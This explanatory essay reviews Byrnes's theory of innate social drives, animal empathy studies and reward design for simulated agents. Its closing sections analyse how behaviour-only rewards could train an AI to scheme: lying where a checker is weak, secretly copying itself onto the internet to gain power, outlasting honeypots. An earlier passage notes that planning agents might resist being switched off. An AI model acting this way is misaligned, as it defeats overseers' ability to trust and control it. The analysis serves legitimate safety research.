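Manipulating specific cell types changed how much the animals wanted company, which directly supports Byrnes's claim that fixed circuits in the hypothalamus can produce social motives. A null result would have weakened his general picture. The location also fits: *Neuroscience of human social instincts* names the medial preoptic hypothalamus as his best guess for where the brain registers that it is thinking about another person. But the neurons Liu and colleagues found track whether a mouse has company. They don't appear to track how the companion feels, and the cloth result is consistent with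 this because cloth has no feelings. The study therefore supports an innate drive for company but doesn't test compassion. Byrnes attributes the two to different circuits and would leave the drive for company out of an AGI.

### Rats that help and rats that avoid doing harm

Compassion requires an animal to care what happens to another. In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues (2014) put one rat in a narrow tube with a door that a second rat could open from outside. Rats freed cagemates and strangers of their own strain, but not strangers of an unfamiliar strain. After living with one rat of the other strain, they also freed strangers of that strain. Rats fostered from birth with another strain later helped strangers of the foster strain but not strangers of their own strain.

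The result fits a friend-or-enemy signal that depends on learning, as in Byrnes's theory. It rules out an inborn template for the appearance of one's own strain, which Byrnes never proposed. The rats could also have opened the door because they wanted company, however the trapped rat felt. Silberberg and colleagues argued for this in *Desire for social contact, not empathy, may explain "rescue" behavior in rats* (2014), and the isolation neurons in the hypothalamus make the idea more plausible.

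*Prosocial choice in rats depends on food-seeking behavior displayed by recipients* (Márquez et al., 2015) used food instead. A rat chose between two arms of a maze. It got the same amount of food in either arm, but one arm also fed its partner. Rats came to prefer the arm that fed both if the partner had visibly tried to reach the food. Company is a less likely motive here, since the partner was nearby in either case. But a rat could do this by responding to its partner's movements, without estimating how its partner felt.

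Byrnes says his circuit isn't needed to explain either helping experiment. For instance, rats might make a particular squeak when they are happy and find that squeak rewarding to hear. The genome could build a detector for that sound as easily as one for spiders, without any need to read learned concepts. He also couldn't find evidence that rats go out of their way to make a rat they dislike suffer, apart from fixed threats and attacks. If they don't, their circuit may produce compassion without spite.

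Experiments on avoiding harm come closer to the mechanism he proposes. In *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats* (2020), Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues let rats get food from either of two levers, then made each rat's preferred lever also shock a neighbouring rat. Many rats pressed that lever less, though some hardly changed. They still pressed it less when it gave twice as much food as the other lever, but not when it gave three times as much. Rats that had been shocked themselves were more reluctant to shock their neighbour.

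Byrnes would expect this effect of experience because, in his theory, a predictor has to learn from an animal's own pain before it can recognise pain in others. But ordinary fear conditioning would also produce it, since a rat that squealed during its own shocks could learn to dread squeals. The rats were also as reluctant to harm strangers as cagemates, which fits his circuit less well. Its friend-or-enemy signal should make a difference, unless rats treat any harmless stranger as a friend.

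Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues also found that rats became less reluctant to cause harm when a drug switched off their anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain. They could still change levers for other reasons, so the drug hadn't just made them inflexible. *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (Carrillo and colleagues, 2019) had already reported neurons there that responded both to a rat's own pain and to another rat's. *Seven computations of the social brain* (Molapour, Hagan and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which rhesus monkeys who had this region removed could no longer learn which pictures brought rewards to others, although they could still learn which brought rewards to themselves. They also kept what they had learned about others before the operation.

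These results are encouraging for Byrnes, who guesses that the predictor that reads other people's feelings is in the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex. They also fit Millidge's view that an overlap between one's own pain and other people's is enough to produce empathy. To tell the two theories apart, researchers would need to know what keeps the overlap from disappearing. They could let a rat witness another rat's distress hundreds of times with no consequences for itself. If Byrnes is right, the rat should keep reading the other's pain, because the predictor stops learning at such moments. An ordinary learner would gradually stop responding. The experimenters would have to rule out boredom, perhaps by checking whether the rat still reacted normally to its own pain and to other sudden sounds.

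Another test is whether monkeys without an anterior cingulate gradually lose their old preferences as they keep making choices. If this region supplies the information behind a social reward, removing it should stop new learning at once, as it did, and the old preferences should then fade because the reward that maintained them has stopped. If they lasted indefinitely, the value monkeys place on other animals' rewards probably doesn't depend on a continuing signal of the kind Byrnes describes.

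### Praise, money and likes

Most of the evidence about approval comes from studies of people. In *Processing of Social and Monetary Rewards in the Human Striatum*, Izuma and colleagues (2008) scanned volunteers' brains while they won money by gambling and while they read flattering judgements that strangers had supposedly made of their character. The money and the praise activated overlapping parts of the striatum, a region that receives many of the brain's reward signals.

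This shows that people value praise, but not that evolution made praise rewarding. Money activates the striatum too, even though people learn its value from what it buys. Praise could come to activate the striatum in the same way if children learned that people who like them treat them better.

Social media lets researchers study the same question outside a scanner. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström et al., 2021) analysed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people. If likes act as rewards, people should post more often when likes are coming in quickly, because they miss more likes by waiting. The posts followed this pattern, and an online experiment confirmed that changing the rate of likes changed how often people posted. The rate of food rewards similarly affects how often a rat presses a lever. But the model takes the value of a like as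 given, so it would work equally well whether that value came from an innate drive, a learned wish for status or the hope of earning money from followers.

Neither study tested Byrnes's idea that the wish for approval comes from strong reactions to people who are attending to us. His idea implies that people who react weakly to someone in the distance but strongly to eye contact care more about being admired than about others' welfare. He tentatively expects this of extraverts and thrill-seekers, whose arousal tends to be low, but says he hasn't checked. He expects the reverse in many autistic people, because they notice people readily but may find eye contact so overwhelming that they avoid it.

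Researchers could measure pupil size, which reflects arousal within about a second, while volunteers watched people who stood at different distances and looked in different directions. They could compare the responses with separate measures of compassion and desire for approval. If the two drives didn't vary as he predicts, that would count against his claim that one circuit produces both. The opposite pattern in autistic people would be harder to interpret, because autism varies so much and affects more than arousal.

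### Learning to be social through bodily care

Some psychologists and neuroscientists think that babies have no innate social drive. On this view, a baby's brain starts with only the general task of regulating the body. A newborn depends on a carer to feed it, keep it warm and calm it down. Because relief repeatedly comes with the same face, voice and smell, the baby learns a concept of its carer and comes to find the carer rewarding. Attachment develops from this, and more complicated social skills develop later.

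The learning rule is much like the one for the maze, with relief in place of food. If relief followed the carer's voice only half the time, the baby would learn to expect about half as much relief on hearing it. Supporters therefore expect unreliable care to disrupt social development as well as upset the baby at the time.

They point out that brain networks involved in adult social life overlap with those that regulate the body, and that newborns don't yet have these networks in their adult form. Experience also has large effects on parenting. Female rats born to inattentive mothers but raised by attentive ones grow up to be attentive mothers. The fostered rats that helped only their foster strain are also consistent with experience shaping social behavior.

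Much of this is compatible with Byrnes's view. The networks that mature late are mainly in the cortex, where he also expects the brain to learn social concepts from experience. Supporters of the learned view acknowledge that a circuit can be innate and still need experience to develop. But they disagree with him over whether the hypothalamus and brainstem contain anything specifically social. The isolation neurons are evidence for his view, because they respond to being alone and not to hunger or restraint. However, the mice had grown up with a mother and siblings, so they could have learned some of what the neurons respond to.

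Both accounts could be partly right. Evolution might have provided an innate need for gentle touch, and mice might learn that other mice are the best source of it. The studies of touch fit this combination well. The combination would explain why animals want company, but a companion's pain would matter to them only if it interfered with the touching.

If the learned view is right and kindness depends on years of physical helplessness, writing the right drives into an AGI's source code won't be enough. The programmers might have to make the AGI depend on people for something, and that dependence would end once it could look after itself, for example by buying its own electricity. Human adults continue to comfort one another and to need comfort, which may help maintain attachment, but a self-sufficient AGI might have no equivalent need.

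### What a wiring map could decide

Byrnes would like neuroscientists to trace the circuit by starting with an innate detector for other people, such as the one for faces, seeing where its outputs go, and studying those targets one at a time. He also hopes for a connectome, a complete map of the connections between neurons, and thinks researchers could finish one for a mouse within years. He expects that, with enough money, they could map a monkey or even a human brain before anyone builds AGI. Even a mouse brain, with about 70 million neurons, is far larger than the adult fruit fly brain that scientists finished mapping in 2024, which has about 140,000.

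A map of the hypothalamus and its connections could contradict several parts of the theory. Byrnes expects the detectors for faces, voices and touch to converge on one signal, but the map might show that they lead to separate circuits for mating, fighting and parenting. He expects at least two predictors of arousal, one using what the animal sees and hears and another using its concepts of bodily feelings. He also expects the friend-or-enemy signal to consist of two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, as he says the neurons for hunger and fullness do in the hypothalamus. If nothing like these arrangements existed, he would have to change the proposed circuit considerably.

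Finding them would be weaker evidence in his favour, since the hypothalamus contains hundreds of small cell groups and someone looking for two that inhibit each other would probably find several such pairs. Liu and colleagues traced connections too, but they could say what their neurons did because they had also recorded them, switched them on and off, and watched the mice. A map made from a dead brain wouldn't show when a predictor stops learning, which is supposed to protect compassion from being unlearned. It would also miss much of the effect of hormones and of chemicals such as oxytocin, which can act away from the synapses where they are released.

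Several maps would be more informative than one. If researchers compared newborn mice with adults, and mice raised in company with mice raised alone, connections found in every group would be good candidates for innate wiring. Connections found only in mice raised in company would support the learned view. Researchers can't make the same comparison in people, because they can't raise anyone in isolation. They would therefore need animal data to interpret even a complete human connectome, and compassion may work differently in those animals than in us.

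## What happens when social drives are given to simulated agents

Programmers can add a drive to a simulated agent by rewriting its reward function, without changing the rest of the agent. Biologists can't do this with a rat. Some programmers have tried it with hunger, envy, guilt and concern for a partner. Their experiments show more cleanly than animal studies can how a particular drive affects a particular learner. But the agents mostly collect apples or pass food in simple game worlds, so the results are weak evidence of how an AGI would behave.

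### The best reward differs from the goal it serves

Evolution selects animals for how well they survive and reproduce, but what an animal finds rewarding is food, warmth or play. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat the choice of rewards as a search problem. They distinguish the reward, which the agent learns from, from fitness, a score for the agent's whole life that the agent never receives. The best reward function is

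r* = the r that maximizes the expected value of F(h)

where h is the history of an agent that lives and learns under r, F is the fitness of that history, and the expectation runs over the environments in which the agent might find itself.

Singh and colleagues tested this in a grid of 36 squares, a version of the food-and-water world that Booth and colleagues later gave their experts. Food and water were in randomly chosen corners for each simulated life. An agent that ate was full for one step, and each such step added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat, and after a drink it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. They tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Each function gave a value between −1 and 1 to every combination of hungry or full and thirsty or not.

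Many of these reward functions did better than any based on fitness alone. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, 0.5 for being full and not thirsty, and 1 for being full and thirsty. It therefore penalized a hungry agent by 0.04 for also being thirsty, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. The size of this penalty mattered a great deal. Some reward functions rewarded relieving thirst so strongly that agents drank far more often and ate too little.

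The penalty probably helps because the agent learns slowly. If only eating brings a reward, the benefit of drinking comes several steps later, after the agent walks back to the food, and the value has to spread backwards along the route as it did in the maze. Making thirst unpleasant rewards drinking immediately. An agent that already knew the rules and could plan the whole trip wouldn't need the penalty, so the best reward depends on the learner as well as the world.

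In another experiment, the search produced something like play. Food was inside closed boxes and escaped unless the agent ate it one step after opening the box. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions made a half-open box less unpleasant to a hungry agent than a closed one. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, and when food appeared, they could eat it at nearly their full rate.

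Human sympathy could have a similar origin, if friendship benefited our ancestors too slowly for each of them to learn its value from scratch. Even a designer who could write down exactly what they wanted from an AGI might get better results by rewarding something else, and would have to find out what. The best reward might also change with the learning algorithm, as Booth and colleagues found.

The results also depend on the environment. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), rewards evolve as simulated agents are born and die. Too much food stopped evolution, while scarce food that moved from time to time led to smaller rewards for movement. Rewards for less important foods were less stable than rewards for normal food. If social rewards behave the same way, simulated evolution would produce reliable concern for others only where others matter a lot to an agent's survival.

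### Needs with a set point

A reward function that gives a fixed amount for food has no way to represent being full. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, instead define reward by the body's needs. Each need has a set point h*, such as a temperature or a glucose level, and the agent's drive D measures how far its present levels h are from all of them:

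D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Keramati and Gutkin show that the formula reproduces several facts about animals if n > m > 1. For example, if n = 4 and m = 2, an agent that is 3 units short of food and 1 unit short of water has a drive of √(81 + 1), or about 9.06. One unit of food lowers this to √(16 + 1), or about 4.12, for a reward of about 4.93. One unit of water lowers it only to 9, for a reward of about 0.06. The same drink would give a reward of 1 to an agent that wasn't hungry, so a strong need makes satisfying other needs less rewarding. This fits the finding that hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.

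If the agent keeps eating, its second unit of food gives a reward of 2.71 and its third 0.41. A fourth would take it past the set point and give −0.41. Bounded needs are attractive for AI safety because a homeostatic agent gains nothing by going past its set point, whereas an agent rewarded for each paperclip gets as much from its billionth as from its first. A homeostatic agent with several needs also can't make up for neglecting one by overdoing another.

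An agent could try to cheat by making itself hungry in order to enjoy eating. If the drive is the distance from one set point, losing a unit and regaining it gives rewards of −1 and then +1, so an agent that valued all times equally would be indifferent. If the agent discounts each later step by a factor of 0.9, the total is −1 + 0.9 = −0.1. Keramati and Gutkin prove more generally that, with any discounting of the future, the behaviour that maximizes reward also minimizes discounted deviation from the set points.

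A later simulation, *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), gave an agent set points of 1 and 2 for two resources in a square space. By 8,000 iterations, the agent was approaching both set points. Such agents can learn to balance their needs, at least when the needs are few and the resources don't move.

Set points limit how much an agent wants at one time, but not how much it will do to secure it. The agent's energy runs down, so it will need food again tomorrow. It also dislikes risk. With the values of n and m used above and a single need, a guaranteed shortage of 1 unit gives a drive of 1, while an even chance of no shortage or a shortage of 2 units gives an average drive of 2. An agent able to make long plans might therefore stockpile food, guard its power supply and resist anyone who could switch it off. Discounting would weaken these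 motives only if it were steep enough to make the agent bad at long projects in general.

The agent also has to know how a meal will affect its body's needs. Keramati and Gutkin propose that animals estimate this from taste, which would explain why they like saccharin, a sweetener with no calories. They simulate an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. A reward based on an estimate of the body's needs is as open to specification gaming as any other.

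### Guilt, envy and a shared orchard

Homeostatic agents can be perfectly balanced and indifferent to each other. One way to change this is to make an agent's reward depend on how much others are getting. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took their formula from the economists Fehr and Schmidt. If N agents get rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, agent i experiences

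Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where each sum runs over the other agents. The α term is a rough model of envy, and the β term of guilt. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose one of five agents has 6 apples and the others have 2 each. Guilt costs the rich agent 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, whereas envy costs each poor one 5 × 4 = 20 divided by 4, or 5. Because agents in a video game rarely score at the same instant, the comparison uses a running total in which older rewards gradually fade.

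Groups of five agents played two games in which each apple gives a reward of 1. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, and anyone who stays behind can eat without working. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and a patch never recovers once agents have picked it bare. Agents in both games can fine each other, which takes 1 from the reward of the agent imposing the fine and 50 from the reward of the agent receiving it. Ordinary actor-critic learners did badly in both games.

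Guilt largely solved Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleared large amounts of waste. Envy didn't help there, because fining an idler doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent could keep the orchard going by fining those who picked too much, though the group lost a huge amount of reward to the fines. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt or envy signal, its benefit disappeared. They concluded that the drives work by punishing selfishness immediately, long before the apples run out. The penalty for thirst worked similarly, rewarding drinking before the agent got back to its food.

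Byrnes would leave hostile drives out of an AGI, and one worry is that nobody would then enforce the rules. Results from the Harvest game give this worry some support, since envy, the more hostile drive, protected the orchard better than guilt did. But in a two-player game, an envious agent also pressed a button that destroyed the other player's uncollected apples, though it gained no apples by doing so. In a similar game, guilty agents gave away apples of their own, but they were easy to exploit, and guilt worked only when most of the group had it.

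The formula would be hard to apply to an AGI and a person. The simulated agents all collect apples and can see each other's running totals. A person has no such total, and even if one existed, it isn't obvious that the AGI's reward should equal it. An envious AGI could also satisfy the formula by making people worse off.

### A reward for influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a social drive that didn't require agents to see each other's rewards. They gave an agent extra reward whenever its action changed what another agent was likely to do. Agent k's reward is

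r = αe + βc

where e is the reward from the game and c measures influence. To compute c, the agent imagines the other actions it could have taken. It then compares the probabilities of agent j's next action, given what k actually did, with the average over those alternatives:

c = Σ D_KL [ p(aⱼ | aₖ, s) ‖ p(aⱼ | s) ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Suppose another agent would normally go left or right with equal probability, but goes right 90% of the time after seeing k move right. The influence is then about 0.53 bits. On average the reward equals the mutual information between the agents' actions, so Jaques and colleagues call it a social form of empowerment.

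The experiments again used Cleanup and Harvest, with five random seeds for the best settings of each type of agent. Agents with the influence reward collected more as a group than ordinary learners or learners that could see others' actions but got no reward for influencing them. They also beat Hughes and colleagues' previous best collective scores of 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest. In one Cleanup run, an influential agent moved only when it was going after an apple. The other agents began to respond to its movements because these indicated apples they couldn't see.

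The formula rewards threats as much as useful signals, and Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might influence others in uncooperative ways. They think this is less likely when agents can influence each other only through messages, because listeners can ignore messages that don't help them. In 100 runs of each game with different settings, agents that were influenced more by messages also tended to earn more reward, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. But the listeners met the same speakers repeatedly, so they could learn to ignore a liar. A person listening to a far more capable AGI might not detect a lie in time. Designers should be more reluctant to copy this drive than any other tested in these games, because it rewards an agent for influencing people whether or not they benefit.

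### Seeing a need and sharing it

Hughes and colleagues based an agent's reward on how it compared with other agents' rewards, and Jaques and colleagues based it on the agent's influence. Neither reward depends on whether another agent is hungry or hurt. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) tested whether knowing about a partner's need is enough for an agent to help, or whether the agent must share some of that need.

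Their simplest world is based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent has food and can either eat it or pass it to a partner that can do nothing. Each has high or low energy, and high energy falls to low with a probability of 0.1 per step. The drive is 0.05 at high energy and 3.00 at low energy. Yoshida and Man compared an agent with only its own drive, one that could also see its partner's energy, one whose drive included half of its partner's, and one with both additions. In the coupled agents,

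D = D_self + 0.5 × D_partner

Over 20 training runs of each type, only the coupled agents learned to sustain both agents for long. Agents that could see their partner's energy but weren't coupled to it hardly ever shared food. Coupled agents that couldn't see it passed food constantly, whether or not the partner needed any, while coupled agents that could see it passed food mainly when the partner was low on energy.

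Looking only one step ahead, an agent with high energy that passes the food instead of eating it has a 10% chance of falling to low energy, an average loss of 0.1 × 2.95, or about 0.29. An uncoupled agent gets nothing in return, however much it knows about its partner. A coupled agent that feeds a hungry partner gains half of 2.95, or about 1.47. If both are hungry, it gains more by feeding itself.

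Yoshida and Man saw from the structure of this world that eating would always be best for a selfish agent, so it was predictable that observation alone would fail. The result still counts against the idea that a sufficiently accurate model of other people produces kindness by itself. It doesn't show that observation is useless when helping eventually benefits the helper, because this partner could never return a favour.

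The same pattern appeared in two larger worlds. In one, the agent had to carry food along a row of five positions to a trapped partner. In the other, both agents moved around a field, and accidents occasionally left one unable to move until the other fed it. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) had earlier reported the food-sharing experiment with the same results, so the two papers aren't independent evidence.

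Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, rebuilt the test with a small hand-written controller in place of a trained network. In a single choice between eating the food and passing it, with the agent's energy at 0.55 and its partner's at 0.20, the agent switched to passing once the coupling strength exceeded about 0.91. In a corridor where the agent had to fetch the food, carry it past a hazard and hand it over, coupling raised the partner's final energy from 0.02 to 0.27 and lowered the agent's own from 0.745 to 0.605. The agent stopped helping when Sanyal cut the coupling or fed it the wrong energy reading.

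In Yoshida and Man's worlds, a partner's collapse ended the episode for both agents, which might have given even a selfish agent some reason to prevent it. Sanyal also ruled out this motive by letting the agent carry on after its partner collapsed. Nothing in the simulation was random, so the 64 repeat runs were identical and add no statistical weight. When living and moving used more energy, none of the tested coupling strengths up to 1 led to a rescue within the time available, so a social drive does not always produce help.

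Byrnes's imagined agent put a woman on a heroin drip because its Sympathy Reward had no limit. An agent coupled to her needs would gain nothing by pushing her pleasure ever higher, because needs have set points. It might still confine her if that were the easiest way to keep her fed, warm and calm. Its programmers would also have to decide what value to assign to a dead partner's need. If they chose zero, the agent would be rewarded for killing a partner in pain as if it had cured her.

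### Reading the partner's state from its expression

In most of these experiments, the simulator solves the symbol grounding problem in advance. Hughes and colleagues gave each agent a list of everyone's recent rewards. In Sanyal's simulation and most of Yoshida and Man's, the reward function reads the partner's energy directly from a variable.

In Yoshida and Man's last experiment, the agent has to work out its partner's energy for itself. A fixed network turns each agent's energy into an "expression" of five numbers that both agents can see. The agent with food trains a decoder to recover its own energy from its own expression, then applies the decoder to its partner's expression and couples itself to this estimate. The table gives the average number of steps the pair survived in the row of five positions, with 95% confidence intervals over 20 runs.

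| Agent with food | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sees partner's expression, no coupling | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Sees decoded energy, no coupling | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Coupled, sees neither | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Coupled, sees expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Coupled, sees decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

This is a small working version of Byrnes's idea that a predictor can learn from an agent's own feelings and then read someone else's. It also avoids the unlearning he worries about, because the decoder trains only on the agent's own expression and energy and so never gets an error signal for responding to the partner. The programmers arranged this by choosing the training data, whereas Byrnes's theory needs a reflex that switches learning off at the right moments.

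Training the decoder clearly helped when the agent could also see its partner's expression or decoded energy. For the agent that was coupled but saw neither, the intervals for trained and untrained decoders overlap. Even a random, untrained decoder led to some helping, which surprised Yoshida and Man, and they don't explain it. Survival time is therefore a poor measure of whether an agent has read its partner correctly, because an agent that hands over food for the wrong reason can also keep its partner alive.

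The experiment still assumes that both agents turn energy into expressions in exactly the same way, and that the agent sees its own expression in the same form as its partner's, which people can't do with their faces without a mirror. The program also identifies for the agent which five numbers belong to the partner. An AGI has no body like ours, so a decoder trained on the AGI's own states might be useless for interpreting a human face.

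The partner can't lie about its needs, object to being fed or want something the agent hasn't thought of, and the agent can't directly alter the partner's expression. If it could, an agent coupled to expressions would have a strong incentive to alter them, just as an agent rewarded for steps would use the paint shaker. Because these worlds leave out the actions that make social rewards dangerous, good behaviour in them is weak evidence that the rewards are safe.

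### Searching for social rewards by simulation

If programmers don't know which social drives to write, they could let a computer try many. *Brain-like AGI project aintelope* announced a project in 2022, after Byrnes had called for such research. The plan was to start with a single agent and test whether a few simple instincts produced complex behaviour and shortened training, then to test whether a few instincts could make groups of agents prosocial. Measuring training time makes sense because the thirst penalty in the food-and-water world seems to have worked by making learning easier. According to *aintelope project update*, the project ran entirely on volunteer work until September 2023.

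A reader suggested a more ambitious version to Byrnes, which involved simulating many agents living together and searching for reward functions that met certain requirements, since the requirements may be easier to state than the reward function is to write. The reader called it naive to expect this alone to solve the problem, but thought the search might be useful alongside theory.

Byrnes replied with his earlier objection to Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward, that a search doesn't help if every option is dangerous. In the food-and-water experiment, for example, all 3,240 candidates depended only on hunger and thirst, so no search among them could have found a reward for helping. Someone has to include a good social drive among the candidates first, and a programmer who wants one that responds to people's feelings must already know how the reward function will detect those feelings.

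He does see a role for trial and error once theorists have found a suitable set of candidates. People differ in the strength of their innate drives, and he thinks that almost any drive causes serious psychological trouble at either extreme. He wouldn't know how to work out the right strengths without data. But the search could take a lot of computation. Trying each reward function in the food-and-water world once takes 243 million steps. Ten drives with five possible strengths each would give nearly 10 million combinations, and testing one properly might mean raising a whole AGI.

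Even a successful search would find drives that suit the simulation. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that learns to feel compassion for other AIs but not for humans. This seems likely if the simulated partners are copies of the agent, as they nearly are in the coupling experiments. Programmers could add simulated people, but the agent would then learn to care about whatever those characters had in common, which might not include anything real people share.

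Yoshida and Man's decoder offers an easy way to start measuring this problem. Researchers could slightly change how the partner's expressions reflect its energy, increase the change step by step, and record when the agent stops feeding a hungry partner or starts feeding a full one. They could also train the agent with many kinds of partner and test it on new kinds. If concern for others failed to carry over between two agents this simple, each with one need and a face made of five numbers, there would be little reason to expect it to carry over from simulated characters to people.

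## Whether a reward must judge thoughts as well as behaviour

Researchers can check whether a simulated agent feeds its hungry partner, but a more capable agent might behave well only because it expects someone to notice if it doesn't. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that almost all the reward functions in use today would eventually produce such an agent. He calls them "behaviorist" after the twentieth-century psychologists who studied only what animals did and refused to discuss thoughts and feelings. The term covers the score in a video game and also the reward models that developers train on examples of good and bad chatbot answers, because those models evaluate only the chatbot's text.

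He worries about scheming, which he defines as pretending to cooperate while looking for opportunities to escape control or do something terrible. By this definition, an AGI that behaved well forever because it never found an opportunity would still be scheming.

### Lying and getting caught

Suppose a lie earns an agent 1 point because it pleases the user, while an honest answer earns nothing. A checker takes off 10 points whenever it detects a lie, which happens with probability p. The average reward for lying is then

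1 − 10p

so lying pays once the checker detects fewer than 10% of lies. A penalty of 100 would lower that threshold to 1%, but the checker will sometimes mistake an honest answer for a lie. If it did so for 2% of surprising truths, each of these would cost the agent 2 points on average, and the agent would learn not to tell people anything surprising.

Some lies are also easier to detect than others. Suppose the checker detects 95% of lies about sums but only 5% of lies about how carefully the agent checked its sources. If the agent tells both kinds equally often, the checker detects half of all lies and the agent loses an average of 4 points per lie. That average combines a loss of 8.5 points per lie about sums with a gain of half a point per lie about sources. An agent that can tell the two kinds apart will become honest about sums and keep lying about sources.

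Byrnes argues qualitatively that an agent can learn to want to follow rules only by sometimes breaking them, and that no checker catches every borderline case. The reward therefore favours the motive "follow the rules" most of the time, but it favours "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them" every time. He expects the agent's motives to drift towards the second because the reward favours it consistently.

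His example of where this could lead is an AGI in a laboratory that wants to copy itself secretly onto the internet. The copy could then gather money and power by any means necessary, which would help the original get nearly anything it wanted. If the original wanted to win video games, its "friend on the outside" could buy it more computing power. If it wanted to write a great scientific paper, the friend could run experiments and hire ghostwriters.

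Byrnes admits that this argument isn't conclusive, because reinforcement learning doesn't usually find the best strategy. The step from trivial lies to seizing power is the least certain part. He compares it to how a small child who enjoys being high up on a climbing frame sincerely says he would like to go to outer space. A desire can naturally grow this way, but plenty of children who like climbing frames don't want to be astronauts.

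### Punishment, simplicity and caution

Byrnes argues that punishing an AGI for taking fake opportunities to misbehave, known as honeypots, might not stop it from wanting to misbehave. He gives the example of a prisoner whom the guards have caught and harshly punished for several escape attempts. If a riot left the guards dead and the front door open, and a bus was waiting to take everyone to a country that wouldn't send them back, nobody would expect him to stay in his cell.

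Punishment taught the prisoner which escapes fail. Byrnes thinks an AGI would similarly have one concept for breaking rules and getting away with it and another for breaking rules and getting caught, so a honeypot would teach it only that it had misjudged that opportunity. It would still like getting away with breaking rules, just as someone who buys a bad scone still likes good ones. Byrnes still recommends honeypots for checking whether training has worked.

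The prisoner wanted his freedom before anyone punished him, though, whereas an AGI early in training might not want to escape at all. The example shows that punishment is bad at removing a strong desire, but not whether it could stop one from forming. Byrnes has to answer that uncaught violations will create the desire, so the strength of his case depends on how many there are and how similar they are.

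Designers also can't rely on an agent to learn "follow the rules" just because it is simpler than a rule with an exception. Byrnes points out that MuZero can learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue. He accepts that simplicity might break a tie, but an agent that has gained from undetected lies has evidence for the exception.

Byrnes doubts that training the checker on many more labelled examples would be enough, because trained classifiers tend to give strange results on unfamiliar inputs, and a capable agent would find those inputs. Penalizing anything unfamiliar would also stop the agent from having new ideas.

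One commenter called this a solved problem in statistics. He proposed that the reward function estimate its own uncertainty and subtract, say, five standard deviations from its score. A strange plan with an estimated reward of 10 and a standard deviation of 3 would then score 10 − 15 = −5. A familiar plan with an estimated reward of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5 would score higher, at 1.5. If a small, safe experiment reduced the strange plan's standard deviation to 1, its score would rise to 5, so the agent would have a reason to investigate new ideas before acting on them. This seems better than a flat penalty, but it works only if the estimated uncertainty is high when the reward estimate is likely to be wrong. A well-made lie may look ordinary enough to receive a low uncertainty estimate.

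Byrnes also grants that programmers could keep an AGI too ignorant of its situation to scheme, but he doubts that such an AGI could help protect the world from more capable ones. Companies have every incentive to train away lies that annoy their customers, but he says those are the obvious lies. His example is o3, an OpenAI model that lied a lot in 2025, but so clumsily that developers could see what to fix.

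### Overseers that are good enough

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested in 2022 that the reward function should get smarter as the agent does. Byrnes wasn't sure what Christiano meant, but guessed that he had in mind AI assistants that help people catch misbehaviour, and objected that these would never be perfect. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in the comments that the assistants need only be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them, which is a high standard but much lower than perfection.

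In the lying example, suppose the assistants detect 92% of lies and the agent can't predict which ones they will miss. Lying is then worth 1 − 9.2 = −8.2 points on average. The agent's estimate of that value rises slightly after each lie that gets through and falls slightly after each one that is caught, so it stays near −8.2. A checker that detected 95% of lies overall but almost none on one subject would be more accurate but much easier to exploit, because the agent could learn to lie about that subject.

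The agent therefore needs to find a pattern in the mistakes before the assistants do. Shah thought Byrnes was assuming that the agent would be brilliant at this while the systems meant to help people would be full of flaws. "Pick an assumption and stick with it!" he wrote. If training can produce an agent clever enough to find the pattern, similar training can produce an assistant that knows to look for it.

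Byrnes had also objected that the assistants would scheme too unless somebody had already solved the problem. Shah proposed starting with a human who isn't scheming. The human oversees the training of a first AI assistant, which helps to oversee a slightly more capable one, and so on. He cited Christiano's earlier proposal, iterated distillation and amplification, as an example. He said there were many ways it could go wrong, and the length of the chain is one of them. If each of ten handovers had a 95% chance of producing an honest assistant, and a failure at any stage ruined the rest, the chain would succeed about 60% of the time.

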